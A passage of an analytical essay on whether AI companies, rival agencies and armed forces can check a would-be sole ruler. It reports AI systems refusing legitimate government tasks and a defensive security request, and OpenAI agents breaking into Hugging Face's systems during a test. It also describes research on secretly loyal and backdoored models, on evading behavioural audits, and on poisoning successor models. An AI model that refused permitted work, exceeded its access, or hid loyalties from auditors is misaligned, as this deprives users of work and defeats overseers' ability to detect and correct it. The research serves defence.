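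Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude presented a security risk, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. They read the 2018 law broadly. It covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" a system, and they took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so a supplier's motives did not matter. Anthropic quotes this passage in its request for a rehearing, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The majority also held that the president and the Secretary of War were responsible for balancing the risks, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

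Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress meant the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security.

### Could Anthropic reach its models?

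In March Michael claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during a military operation. In her order, Judge Lin treats as undisputed the company's answer that it has no access to a model after delivering it. A deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself. Updating it means training a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before allowing its use. Even the limits on surveillance and weapons were only contractual promises, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them on the department's networks.

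Michael dropped the claim in a second statement a week later. The government then focused on the risk that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin did not find that persuasive either. The department decides when to install new versions, and it had no evidence that its tests would miss tampering. She reasoned that any AI model is hard to inspect, so that difficulty could not explain why the department had singled out Anthropic.

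The D.C. Circuit judges paid more attention to what happens before delivery. At a hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their ruling relied on Anthropic's ability to enforce its restrictions "through model training". Claude had already refused some government users' tasks, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system built on it would "fail to engage".

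The government had pointed Lin to refusals of this kind at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. She noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident shows that trained refusals can get in the way of legitimate work, but not that Anthropic intended them to.

The two courts can both be right about the technology, since a company may be unable to change a model after delivery but still have shaped its behaviour beforehand. But the appeals court's reasoning could weaken one of the few checks that work on a closed network, which is training a model to disobey certain orders. That training may now be grounds for excluding a company from defence work, even when the company is open about it. A would-be ruler could use the same power to remove the models most likely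 to refuse him, without having to explain how he planned to use the others.

The department signed an agreement with OpenAI even though cloud-only deployment leaves OpenAI with more practical control during an operation than Anthropic had. This suggests that technical reach mattered less to the department than who would decide which lawful uses to allow.

### How much protection the courts gave

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The Trump administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* as ongoing in November.

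The courts slowed the government down, and the March injunction mattered more than the final judgment. Hegseth's six-month transition would have ended on about 27 August, the day Lin made her final ruling, so without the injunction the department could have removed Claude completely before she ruled the designation unlawful. But the injunction took 27 days, and some agencies had obeyed the orders the same afternoon. Although 27 days is quick for a court, it is much too slow to stop a coup that succeeds or fails within a week.

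The dispute is also only indirect evidence about what would happen during a seizure of power. It began as a disagreement over what a customer could do with a product. The government was not trying to cancel an election, and it argued its case before judges and appealed when it lost. A would-be sole ruler might ignore the injunction or arrest the executives who sought it. But the dispute did show how much pressure a government can put on a company with ordinary procurement powers, and how readily agencies act on a social media post.

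Anthropic had broad support in its D.C. Circuit case. The docket lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, industry associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. AFPI says it filed the only brief on the government's side. Although Anthropic's supporters were willing to say that the government had gone too far, OpenAI's models remained available to the department throughout.

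### Would any state tolerate an independent AI company?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks the conflict was close to inevitable. The argument in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* runs roughly as follows:

1. Rules matter only if somebody has the power to enforce them. International law, for example, has no enforcer above the states themselves.
2. Some capabilities are powerful enough to limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, but it can't treat North Korea the same way, because North Korea has nuclear weapons.
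3. AI may become that powerful. Amodei himself has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
4. A company that controls such AI and insists on the final say over its use is therefore building a power base that could rival the American military.
5. The United States will not tolerate an independent power base of that kind.

Thompson concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or else expect the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei. He does not want the company destroyed, and he concedes that current models are nowhere near rivalling the military.

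That concession weakens the argument as a defence of what happened in February. If the danger lies in the future, the government had time to pass a law or find another supplier. The fourth premise also doesn't follow from the third. A company that refuses to supply its product for two uses gains no power to command anyone, and a customer who can replace the product within hours hardly depends on the company. The fourth premise becomes true only if the company gets so far ahead that no substitute exists.

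The fifth premise also needs qualifying. Democracies tolerate many independent centres of power, including courts, regional governments and newspapers, and protect some of them by law. Thompson could fairly reply that none of these has anything like a nuclear weapon. But the premise is then a prediction about how governments behave when they feel threatened, not a claim about whether they ought to or whether a court should let them.

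As a prediction, it should be taken seriously because it implies that companies will be poor long-term counterweights to a head of state. A weak company can't stop him, and he has a reason to absorb one that looks likely to become strong enough before it does. The leading company in the four-holder example was likewise most exposed to its rivals just before it became unbeatable. Thompson's two options leave out the possibility that several companies stay close in capability, which would reduce the danger. The government would then depend less on any one of them and have less reason to fear it.

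Thompson also quotes and endorses a separate argument from Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. Luckey asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He points out that applying limits which sound simple requires judgement. Someone has to decide what counts as autonomous, or whether defending an aircraft during an attack is defensive. If a contract contains those words, a supplier that voters cannot remove gets a say in military policy. Luckey has an interest in the answer because his company sells autonomous weapons, but his point about vague terms is good.

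His argument is strongest when the government answers to voters and Congress has set sensible limits. Even then, it shows only that the military should be free to reject a supplier's terms, which nobody in the dispute denied, and not that the government may ruin a company for offering them. When the government is escaping the control of elections and courts, the argument no longer holds, because obeying the president no longer means obeying the voters. It is hard for a company to know when that point has come.

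Supporters of the government's power over suppliers also have to explain who will fill the gaps in the law. Thompson agrees with Anthropic that AI removes practical obstacles that used to protect people from surveillance, and he wants Congress to respond with new laws. Until it does, "any lawful use" lets officials do anything the law does not yet forbid. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel signed one of the briefs supporting Anthropic, so opposition to the designation extended beyond the president's usual critics.

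### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Four days after Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit, it joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing an agreement with Trump at the White House, NDTV Profit reported. The commitments cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty for breaking it, but a company that does so may well anger a president who has other ways to put pressure on it.

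On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael from the Department of War, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role.

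An ordinary reason to have such a committee is that several agencies deal with the same few companies and may contradict one another without coordination, as they did when some explored using Mythos while the Pentagon was excluding its maker. But its members also oversee intelligence gathering, investigations of companies and the military's technology. If these agencies acted separately, a company in trouble with one might get support from another. A committee that answers to the president makes that less likely. On AI policy, the security agencies and the armed forces start to look like one holder rather than rivals.

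### What happened to Yukos

Russia shows how much further a government can go when its courts do not stop it. In 2003 Yukos was one of the country's largest oil companies, and its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was funding opposition parties. Armed officers arrested him on his plane in Siberia that October, and he spent ten years in prison.

The tax authorities meanwhile claimed more than $20 billion from Yukos in back taxes and penalties. In December 2004 the government auctioned off the company's main oil-producing subsidiary to cover the debt. An almost unknown new company won the auction, and the state oil company Rosneft bought the winner within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006 and ceased to exist the next year.

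International judges disagreed about Russia's motive. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that Russia had denied Yukos a fair trial and enforced the tax claims disproportionately, but it did not find proof that the claims were a pretext for taking the company. In 2014, when Rosneft had been pumping Yukos's oil for almost a decade, an arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, and awarded its former majority shareholders about $50 billion.

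None of this required a nationalisation law. The Russian government needed only prosecutors, tax inspectors and an auction, all of which most governments could use. The important differences from Anthropic's case were that Russian judges did not halt the process and the chief executive was in jail throughout. Even so, nearly 14 months passed between the arrest and the auction. In a period of rapid AI progress, a company's value might rise or fall greatly in that time.

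A government that took an AI company by force might get its data centres and current models but lose much of its ability to build better ones, because the company depends on researchers who can resign, join a competitor or move abroad. This gives AI companies some protection that Yukos lacked, since an oilfield keeps producing whoever owns it. The protection will shrink as AI takes over more of the research, because a government could absorb a company whose models can improve themselves nearly as easily as an oilfield.

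## How a first mover could compromise its rivals' AI systems

A first mover with good enough AI might weaken its rivals without their knowledge. It could plant a hidden disposition in the models they use, break into their systems, or exploit a fault in a supplier they share. Several holders that look like separate counterweights might then fail at the same time. By contrast, the US government's campaign against Anthropic and Russia's against Yukos were public, so anyone who wanted to object could see what was happening.

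A small amount of damage could be enough to end a rival coalition's majority. In the four-holder example, the small company, the agency and the army had a combined strength of 12 against the leading company's 10. The coalition would lose its majority if the leading company disabled two points of that strength, leaving each side with 10, or turned systems worth one point to its own side, leaving each with 11.

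### Secret loyalties

Researchers use "principal" to mean whoever a secretly loyal model really serves. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* counts a loyalty as secret only if nobody has disclosed it to the model's operators, auditors or users. If a president openly orders the army's AI to obey him personally, that loyalty is dangerous but not secret, so other people can object to it.

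Such loyalties can be simple or sophisticated. According to *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, which summarises the same work, some would activate only on a particular signal, while others would constantly look for opportunities to help the principal. The model might take one fixed action, such as inserting a particular flaw into software, or judge for itself what would help most.

The balance between rivals is in danger because many of them may use the same developer's models. An intelligence agency may use a model to analyse reports, an army to plan operations, and a competing AI company to write code. The developer's chief executive could then have hidden influence inside all three.

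*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a scenario, set in late 2028, in which Chinese intelligence corrupts a popular American coding model so that it writes subtly unsafe software for American customers. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the software. The developer discovers the problem nine months later, and by then nobody can tell which code is safe. Chinese intelligence has to break in to corrupt the model, but the head of the developer would already have access.

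No deployed frontier model is publicly known to have a deliberate secret loyalty. The nearest case is Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 users found that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

Even a suspicious pattern may be hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) describes a test of five coding models by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton in May 2026. Three of the four Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws when the user claimed to work for the US government. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, the increase was about 130 per cent. But another Chinese model had the best security score of all five, and Booz Allen found no evidence that anyone had inserted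 the flaws on purpose. An agency that got similar results from a domestic supplier would have reason to investigate, but little basis for accusing the company of planning a coup.

### How a loyalty could pass to later models

Companies replace their models every few months, so a secret loyalty built into only one model might be of little use. Forethought describes how a chief executive could pass the loyalty on to later models. He replaces the company's engineers with AI that obeys him and orders it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models do the same to their successors, which eventually help design the systems an army buys. The army may test these systems carefully, but by then the secretly loyal models have had plenty of time to prepare them for the tests.

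This would require AI that can do most AI research by itself. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, therefore treats such attacks as potentially catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research.

Experiments have shown a much simpler kind of inheritance. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained a small open model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers alone, and repeated the process for ten generations. Asked to choose an animal, the model trained to prefer owls mentioned them every time. The next generation did so in 55.6 per cent of its answers and the tenth in 21.1 per cent, while the original model never did in 300 answers.

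After the first step, the preference faded by about 10 per cent per generation, a rate that would halve it every six or seven generations. A harmless liking for owls is very different from a plan to help someone take over a country. The team had also picked two of its three starting models partly because their output suited the experiment. But in Forethought's scenario, the models would pass on the loyalty deliberately, so they could check whether it was fading and strengthen it.

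The preference could also remain in the model without showing in its answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard opening instructions, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still detected the preference on every test question. An auditor who read only the answers would have concluded that the preference was gone.

This kind of inheritance usually works only if the two models share a base model or already behave alike. A holder that trains its own model from scratch therefore has some protection, while an agency that adapts a copy of someone else's model has much less.

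### Why an audit might miss it

Arms inspectors have sometimes had physical evidence, but a model's weights give no comparable outward sign of which orders it will obey. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) illustrates this difference with a Cold War example. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had the same first stage, but only the SS-20 was banned, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons.

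Auditors have to look for a secret loyalty by testing how the model behaves, and a well-hidden one may not show up. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open models to serve a particular politician. In about 70 per cent of test conversations where the user already held extreme views that would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, for example through sabotage or political violence. They almost never did so when the user's views were different or would have helped someone else.

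The researchers then tried five ways of exposing the loyalty through conversation. All five failed completely when the auditors knew only that models can have secret loyalties, and still failed when the auditors knew which situation would activate this one. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, the best result was a 17 per cent detection rate, from asking one of the models directly.

Guessing whom an AI system is secretly loyal to would take many tests. If an auditor can think of 50 possible principals and 200 situations that might activate a loyalty, and needs 20 conversations to test each combination, the audit would take 200,000 conversations. It would still fail if the right combination weren't on the list.

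These results do not show that a useful loyalty would escape detection. In some versions of the models, the loyalty activated in no more than 3 per cent of conversations with an automated auditor, even when the auditor knew what to look for. A loyalty that rarely activates is hard to find, but a plotter could not rely on it. Forethought judged in a January 2026 note that behavioural tests could probably catch a secret loyalty in the AI of the time. That may still be true of loyalties that affect much of what a model does.

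Auditors can also look inside the model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which teams found a hidden objective this way without being told what it was. But the paper's own experiments show that how visible a planted behaviour is depends heavily on how the developer trained it in. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor searched medical models for planted biases. Three internal tools all helped it find racial bias, but one of them made it worse at finding age bias. A developer can also train a model to defeat a particular tool, as *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) demonstrates. Asking the model is also unreliable because it may be unable to report an objective that it has, as *Did you lie?* (2026) notes.

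In November 2026 Microsoft showed that an attacker might not need to train a model to plant a backdoor in it. Its researchers changed fewer than ten rarely active neurons, the small units that make up a model, and the model behaved normally until it met a chosen signal, such as a particular date (Help Net Security, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). Advanced AI could spot the changes, but reliably only when it could compare the model with its original weights. Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, pointed out in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had not given detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs.

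Comparing its copy of the AI system with the developer's original would help an army detect changes someone had made on the way from the developer, but it wouldn't reveal a loyalty the developer had planted, because the original would contain it too.

Auditing becomes even harder if the developer has much better AI than the auditor. Forethought argues that the auditor may lack the tools to find what the developer's AI has hidden, and may not get full access to the model or its training data. The developer might also test each attempt privately against the auditor's methods. Suppose an audit catches 90 per cent of attempts. If a developer can make 20 independent attempts and submit only one that passes, its chance of success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Such an audit may therefore offer little protection unless the auditor keeps some of its methods secret.

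### Breaking into several rivals at once

A first mover that has not supplied its rivals' AI could try to break into it. Forethought argues that four separate organisations' systems may have the same weaknesses, which would make hacking them all at the same time less difficult than it sounds. If one project's AI is much better at military research than anyone else's, the armed forces may have that AI design most of their equipment. If the work is rushed, the AI may reuse the same software and techniques throughout, and an attacker could then take over most of the systems after finding only a few flaws.

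An accident in July 2024 shows how quickly a shared fault can spread. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. The crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks that had little to do with one another but all used CrowdStrike's software.

The attacker could target an AI adviser instead of weapons. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army uses the same AI adviser because it is better than the alternatives. A few officers hack it and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. This would make it harder for soldiers to find out what their colleagues think. Coup plotters have traditionally seized the radio station for the same purpose.

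AI has already broken into other organisations' systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early reports, including Mint's *OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face*, said the agents did this to get the test answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later concluded that they had mainly been trying to understand how the test was scored, and that about 700 of them had taken part. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

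These cases show that large groups of agents can get into a real company's systems without being told to. They are weaker evidence of how a planned attack on several well-defended rivals would go, because Hugging Face did not have the defenses of an army on alert and the agents did not have to disable anything at an agreed time. But a deliberate attacker could choose its targets and put much more effort into staying hidden.

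The intrusion also casts some doubt on Banerjee and Aarne's reassuring judgement that current models lacked the intelligence, awareness and independence to scheme on someone's behalf. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack that their developer had not authorised, although they were not secretly working for anyone.

### Suppliers in common

Rivals with different AI models may still run them on the same equipment. Nvidia, with 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value, is the obvious common supplier. Google and Amazon design their own chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures those as well as Nvidia's, and by most estimates makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips.

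During a coup, a flaw in the chips that holders already own could be much worse than a chip shortage. If TSMC stopped production, holders could not expand, but their existing chips would keep working. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that the security firm Eclypsium altered AI models' answers by tampering with the machines that ran them. In one case, the tampering made a model give a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Eclypsium used an Nvidia platform but thought other hardware could be vulnerable too. The attack requires access to the right network and works only if certain protections are off, and Nvidia said that strong memory protections can block it.

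Cloud computing is less concentrated than chips, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold a little over 60 per cent of the market for cloud infrastructure. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted banks, shops and the messaging app Signal for much of a day. People resisting a coup might use Signal to contact one another.

The continental United States has three main power grids, and data centres cluster in a few places. Data centres used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023, according to the Electric Power Research Institute. In July 2024 a power-line fault in the north of the state caused about 60 of them to disconnect from the grid at once and switch to backup power. This suggests that a short blackout would do less harm than the clustering implies, but a long one could exhaust their backup fuel.

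Counting the AI developers that serve the armed forces can also overstate the number of independent systems. According to Help Net Security, Anduril works with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta. Microsoft has built many of its own products on OpenAI's models, so Anduril and Palantir may depend on the same base model. Anthropic, one of the few alternatives, has been excluded from defence work.

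### How shared faults change the odds

Suppose three counterweights each have a 0.2 chance of failing when someone tries to seize power. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.2³, or 0.008. If they fail only through a shared fault that disables all three, that chance is 0.2, which is 25 times higher even though each counterweight is just as reliable.

Most real cases would lie between these extremes. Let c be the probability of a shared fault, and q the probability that each counterweight fails by itself when there is no shared fault. The probability that all three fail is

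c + (1 − c) × q³.

If the probability of a shared fault, c, is 0.05 and each counterweight still has an overall failure rate of 0.2, then q, the probability that a counterweight fails without the shared fault, is about 0.16. The probability that all three fail is 0.054. Adding a fourth counterweight of the same kind lowers the probability that all fail only to 0.051. Keeping three but halving the probability of the shared fault, with each one's overall failure rate unchanged, lowers it to 0.031. In this example, reducing the shared weakness lowers the risk more than adding another organisation does.

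This calculation treats shared faults as accidents. But a first mover would look for them and use them when it was ready, so the true value of c might be higher than an estimate based on past breakdowns.

### What the defenders can do

Defenders have some advantage over an intruder because they can inspect their own code and repair it before anyone attacks. If their AI is about as good as the attacker's, it may find most of the same flaws. But they still have to install the repairs everywhere, since one unrepaired flaw may be enough to let the attacker in.

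Defenders also need AI that will do the work. Hugging Face's security team first tried a leading American model, but its safety filters blocked the task, according to Mint. The team used an open-weight Chinese model instead. A holder that relies solely on someone else's model could lose its best defensive tool during an attack, and the supplier might be the attacker.

Disconnecting a network from the internet makes intrusion harder and keeps out many shared faults, but it does little against a secret loyalty already in the weights. A loyalty that activates on a certain date, like the hidden behaviour in Microsoft's demonstration, needs no message from outside. An isolated network also has to accept new models and repairs occasionally, and each delivery could bring in something harmful.

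Separately built models offer better protection against a secret loyalty, because one developer's models are then less likely to corrupt all the others. This also applies to AI that monitors other AI. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that someone with access to the training process could corrupt the monitor too, so it recommends getting monitoring tools from an independent source. But models trained on similar data may have similar flaws, and using a second developer may mean accepting weaker AI.

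A good record of a model's training data would make it harder to plant a loyalty in the model. In the experiment with models loyal to a politician, Lamerton and Roger had another AI rate samples of the training data for how worrying they were. When an eighth of the data was harmful, five of the seven most worrying samples came from the harmful part. When only a thirty-second was harmful, one in three did. Those counts are tiny, and the owl experiment shows that a model can pick up a trait from data that looks innocent. Forethought therefore wants companies to keep tamper-proof records of everything they train on, so that investigators can check where the data came from as well as what it contains.

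Defenders can also limit the damage from a model they don't fully trust. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft advises organisations to give AI agents only the permissions they need and to require human approval for important actions. An army that followed this advice would lose some of the speed it bought the AI for, and would need to keep enough people who could refuse approval.

The attacker also takes a serious risk, because the more institutions use a corrupted model, the more chances there are for someone to find its hidden loyalty. If each of ten institutions has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. If all ten rely on the same audit, that chance may be only 10 per cent, so the auditors need to be independent as well.

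Discovery would give the other holders hard evidence of a plot before it succeeds, which they usually lack. They might still be unable to remove the model quickly. The Department of War gave itself six months to replace Claude, and a first mover who knew it had been discovered would have a strong reason to act within that time.

The first mover would then have to rely on hidden behaviour it had never been able to test in full. If a coup required that behaviour to work in three separate institutions, and it was 70 per cent reliable in each, as Lamerton and Roger measured, the chance of it working in all three would be about 34 per cent. A fault common to all three would improve those odds, because the first mover would need it to work only once.

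## Rival armies and security agencies

Many rulers deliberately keep two or more armed forces that could fight each other. A president might have an army under the defence ministry, a guard that answers to him personally, and militarised police under the interior ministry. If the army marched on the palace, the guard could stop it. Political scientists call this practice counterbalancing.

Rulers set up rival armies and security agencies to protect themselves. A guard that stops a general from seizing power does nothing to stop the president who commands it from cancelling an election. Still, these forces look like natural rivals to a would-be sole ruler because they have the weapons that AI companies lack. We therefore need to know when they would restrain the ruler they were built to protect, and whether they would still do so if AI replaced most of the soldiers.

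### How rulers keep their forces apart

Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, reports that Arab states had 55 coup attempts between March 1949 and the end of 1980, about half of them successful. Attempts in Syria and Iraq then became much rarer, and Hafez al-Asad and Saddam Hussein both stayed in power despite military defeats. Quinlivan attributes this largely to the way they and the Saudi royal family organised their forces:

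- The parallel force takes its orders from the ruler by a route that bypasses the defence ministry, so a rebellious defence minister can't tell it to stand down.
- The forces have separate bases. Saudi Arabia built "military cities" for its army near the borders and likely invasion routes, and stationed large National Guard units between the army and the capital.
- Several security agencies have overlapping duties. They watch the army and one another, and each has its own line to the leadership, so no single agency can keep a plot out of the ruler's sight.
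- Rulers fill the most sensitive posts with people from their own family, tribe or religious group.

A parallel force needs to be strong enough to fight disloyal units near the places that matter most to the regime, even if it could not win a civil war. It also needs weapons similar to the army's so that officers take it seriously. Numbers alone are not enough. Iraq's Popular Army, a party militia, may have reached 650,000 members during the war with Iran, but it had little training and often collapsed when the Iranians attacked. The Republican Guard started that war with only about a brigade. Even when Saddam sent it to the front, one unit went back to protect the capital.

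A ruler can also find only a limited number of loyal people. Asad relied on the Alawites, a religious minority who made up 12 per cent of Syria's population. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 for every 1,000 Syrians. A government facing serious internal conflict may need 20 per 1,000, as Britain did in Northern Ireland. Rulers who want a large army therefore have to recruit from groups they do not fully trust.

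### When a counterweight also restrains the ruler

A commander can obstruct a ruler only if he can refuse an order and keep his job long enough to matter. Counterbalancing usually makes this harder, because the ruler chooses commanders for their loyalty and can dismiss them. A commander is harder to dismiss if his soldiers come from his own tribe or region, or if he has his own source of money. A law might also require someone other than the ruler to approve his dismissal.

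Forces without these protections can still become less obedient over time. The political scientist Erica De Bruin argues, in a passage quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, that presidential guards, secret police and militias develop interests of their own. Those interests give a guard much more reason to oppose a ruler who wants to disband it than one who cancels an election but leaves its budget alone.

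Rival intelligence services have a similar weakness as a check. Each may notice if another starts plotting, but they all report to the ruler. If the ruler is the plotter, an agency would have to take its evidence to a court, a parliament or a newspaper, and the law may forbid that.

A united army that refuses to take part in politics can restrain a ruler more effectively than several rival armies. In November 2020, while President Trump was refusing to accept his election defeat, De Bruin told Hamilton College, where she teaches, that sympathetic militias and local police would not be enough to keep him in office. She said he would need the military, and she thought its professional ethics would stop it from helping. On this account, the check was the soldiers' shared belief that they should stay out of politics, which dividing them into rival forces would not necessarily have strengthened.

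### What De Bruin found

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested whether counterbalancing works as rulers hope by combining data on security forces in many countries with studies of 16 coup attempts, 12 of which had failed. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, says that for the book that followed, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, she compiled data on 110 countries over fifty years from more than 2,200 sources. The data cover who supervised each force, who served in it, how it was equipped and where it was based, so she could identify the forces that were in a position to oppose the army.

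Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who kept separate armed forces as counterweights. De Bruin considered two explanations. Plotters might find it harder to coordinate across these forces, because their commanders rarely meet and a meeting would look suspicious. Alternatively, members of the counterweight might resist the coup because the new rulers could demote or disband them. The case studies mainly supported the second explanation.

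Counterweights did not make coup attempts rarer, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. Ghana is one of the clearest examples in De Bruin (2020). President Kwame Nkrumah had expanded his guard regiment and planned a national militia, and army officers suspected that he meant to replace them. In February 1966, while he was travelling to Vietnam, an army colonel moved troops towards the capital, and the plotters captured the palace, the defence ministry and the radio station. A police commissioner then complained in a speech that Nkrumah had built a "private army" with modern weapons while neglecting the national one.

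A new counterweight makes the ruler safer only if it lowers a coup's chance of success by enough to outweigh the extra attempts that resentment provokes. The chance of losing power to a coup in a given year is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 4 per cent and 50 per cent, which makes the ruler's risk 2 per cent. If a new guard lowers the chance of success to 30 per cent but resentment doubles the chance of an attempt for the first year, the risk that year rises to 2.4 per cent. It falls to 1.2 per cent once the resentment fades and attempts return to their old rate.

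The kind of force seems to matter. De Bruin found that new popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, but found no significant effect from new presidential guards or militarised police. Sierra Leone and Cuba both created paramilitary police without a coup like Ghana's.

Counterweights also made a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war, although most attempts do not lead to one. De Bruin contrasts two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war. Any arrangement that relies on armed rivals to stop one another carries this risk, because stopping a coup may require fighting.

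### Reasons to doubt these results

De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule out another explanation for the extra coup attempts. Rulers who already fear a coup are more likely to create a new force, so the new force may not have provoked the attempts.

Other researchers disagree with De Bruin about whether counterbalancing works at all. *Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth, 2016) reviews a study by Tobias Böhmelt and Ulrich Pilster, which found that counterbalancing had no relationship with the success of coups and that attempts were most common when rulers counterbalanced very little or a great deal. Jonathan Powell found that coups were rarer and less successful where paramilitary forces were large compared with the army, but that the number of separate military organisations made no difference. The economist Jerg Gutmann wrote in a note on De Bruin's book that his own research had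 left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He also wanted to know how her results on coup success would change with other measures of it.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers counted. A navy adds to the number of military organisations, but it can't do much to stop tanks outside the presidential palace. Powell's result suggests that two strong forces could be a better defence than one strong force and four weak ones. The same may well be true of organisations with AI.

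Rulers may not have been much safer even where coups became rare. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa between 1950 and 2013, found that coup-proofing kept rulers in office longer, but the general risk of a coup remained high.

None of these studies shows whether counterweights restrain the ruler. De Bruin says that her book is about traditional military coups, not attempts by leaders to extend their own power, and that it focuses on countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States. Her evidence is therefore much more relevant to a general seeking sole rule than to a president who already commands the forces.

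### Why most soldiers stand aside

If Singh is right in *Seizing Power* that officers join the side they expect to win, each officer's choice depends on what he thinks the others will do.

Soldiers' expectations about each other can keep an unpopular government in power. A soldier who dislikes the government may still arrest protesters because he expects his colleagues to do the same and to punish him if he refuses. These expectations can also bring down a popular government in a few hours if plotters claim to have the army behind them and nobody contradicts them. Davidson notes on AXRP that the claim has to be believable, so plotters don't say that the whole country has always been on their side.

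A small calculation shows why the plotters don't need much support. Suppose a commander can join a coup, resist it or stand aside. Being on the winning side is worth 10 to him, being on the losing side costs him 40, and standing aside is worth 0. If p is the chance that the coup succeeds, joining is worth

10p − 40(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above 0.8. Resisting is worth 10(1 − p) − 40p, which is positive only if p is below 0.2. He stands aside whenever the chance of success is between 20 and 80 per cent. The plotters can therefore get past him without convincing him that they will win. They need him to think only that they might.

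A presidential guard is in a different position, because the new rulers may disband it. Suppose its commander expects to lose 30 if the coup succeeds, even if he does nothing. Standing aside is then worth −30p, and resisting is better whenever p is below 0.5. Joining the plotters would help him only if he trusted them to spare the guard. This could explain De Bruin's finding that counterweights work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to fight.

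### Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Russia

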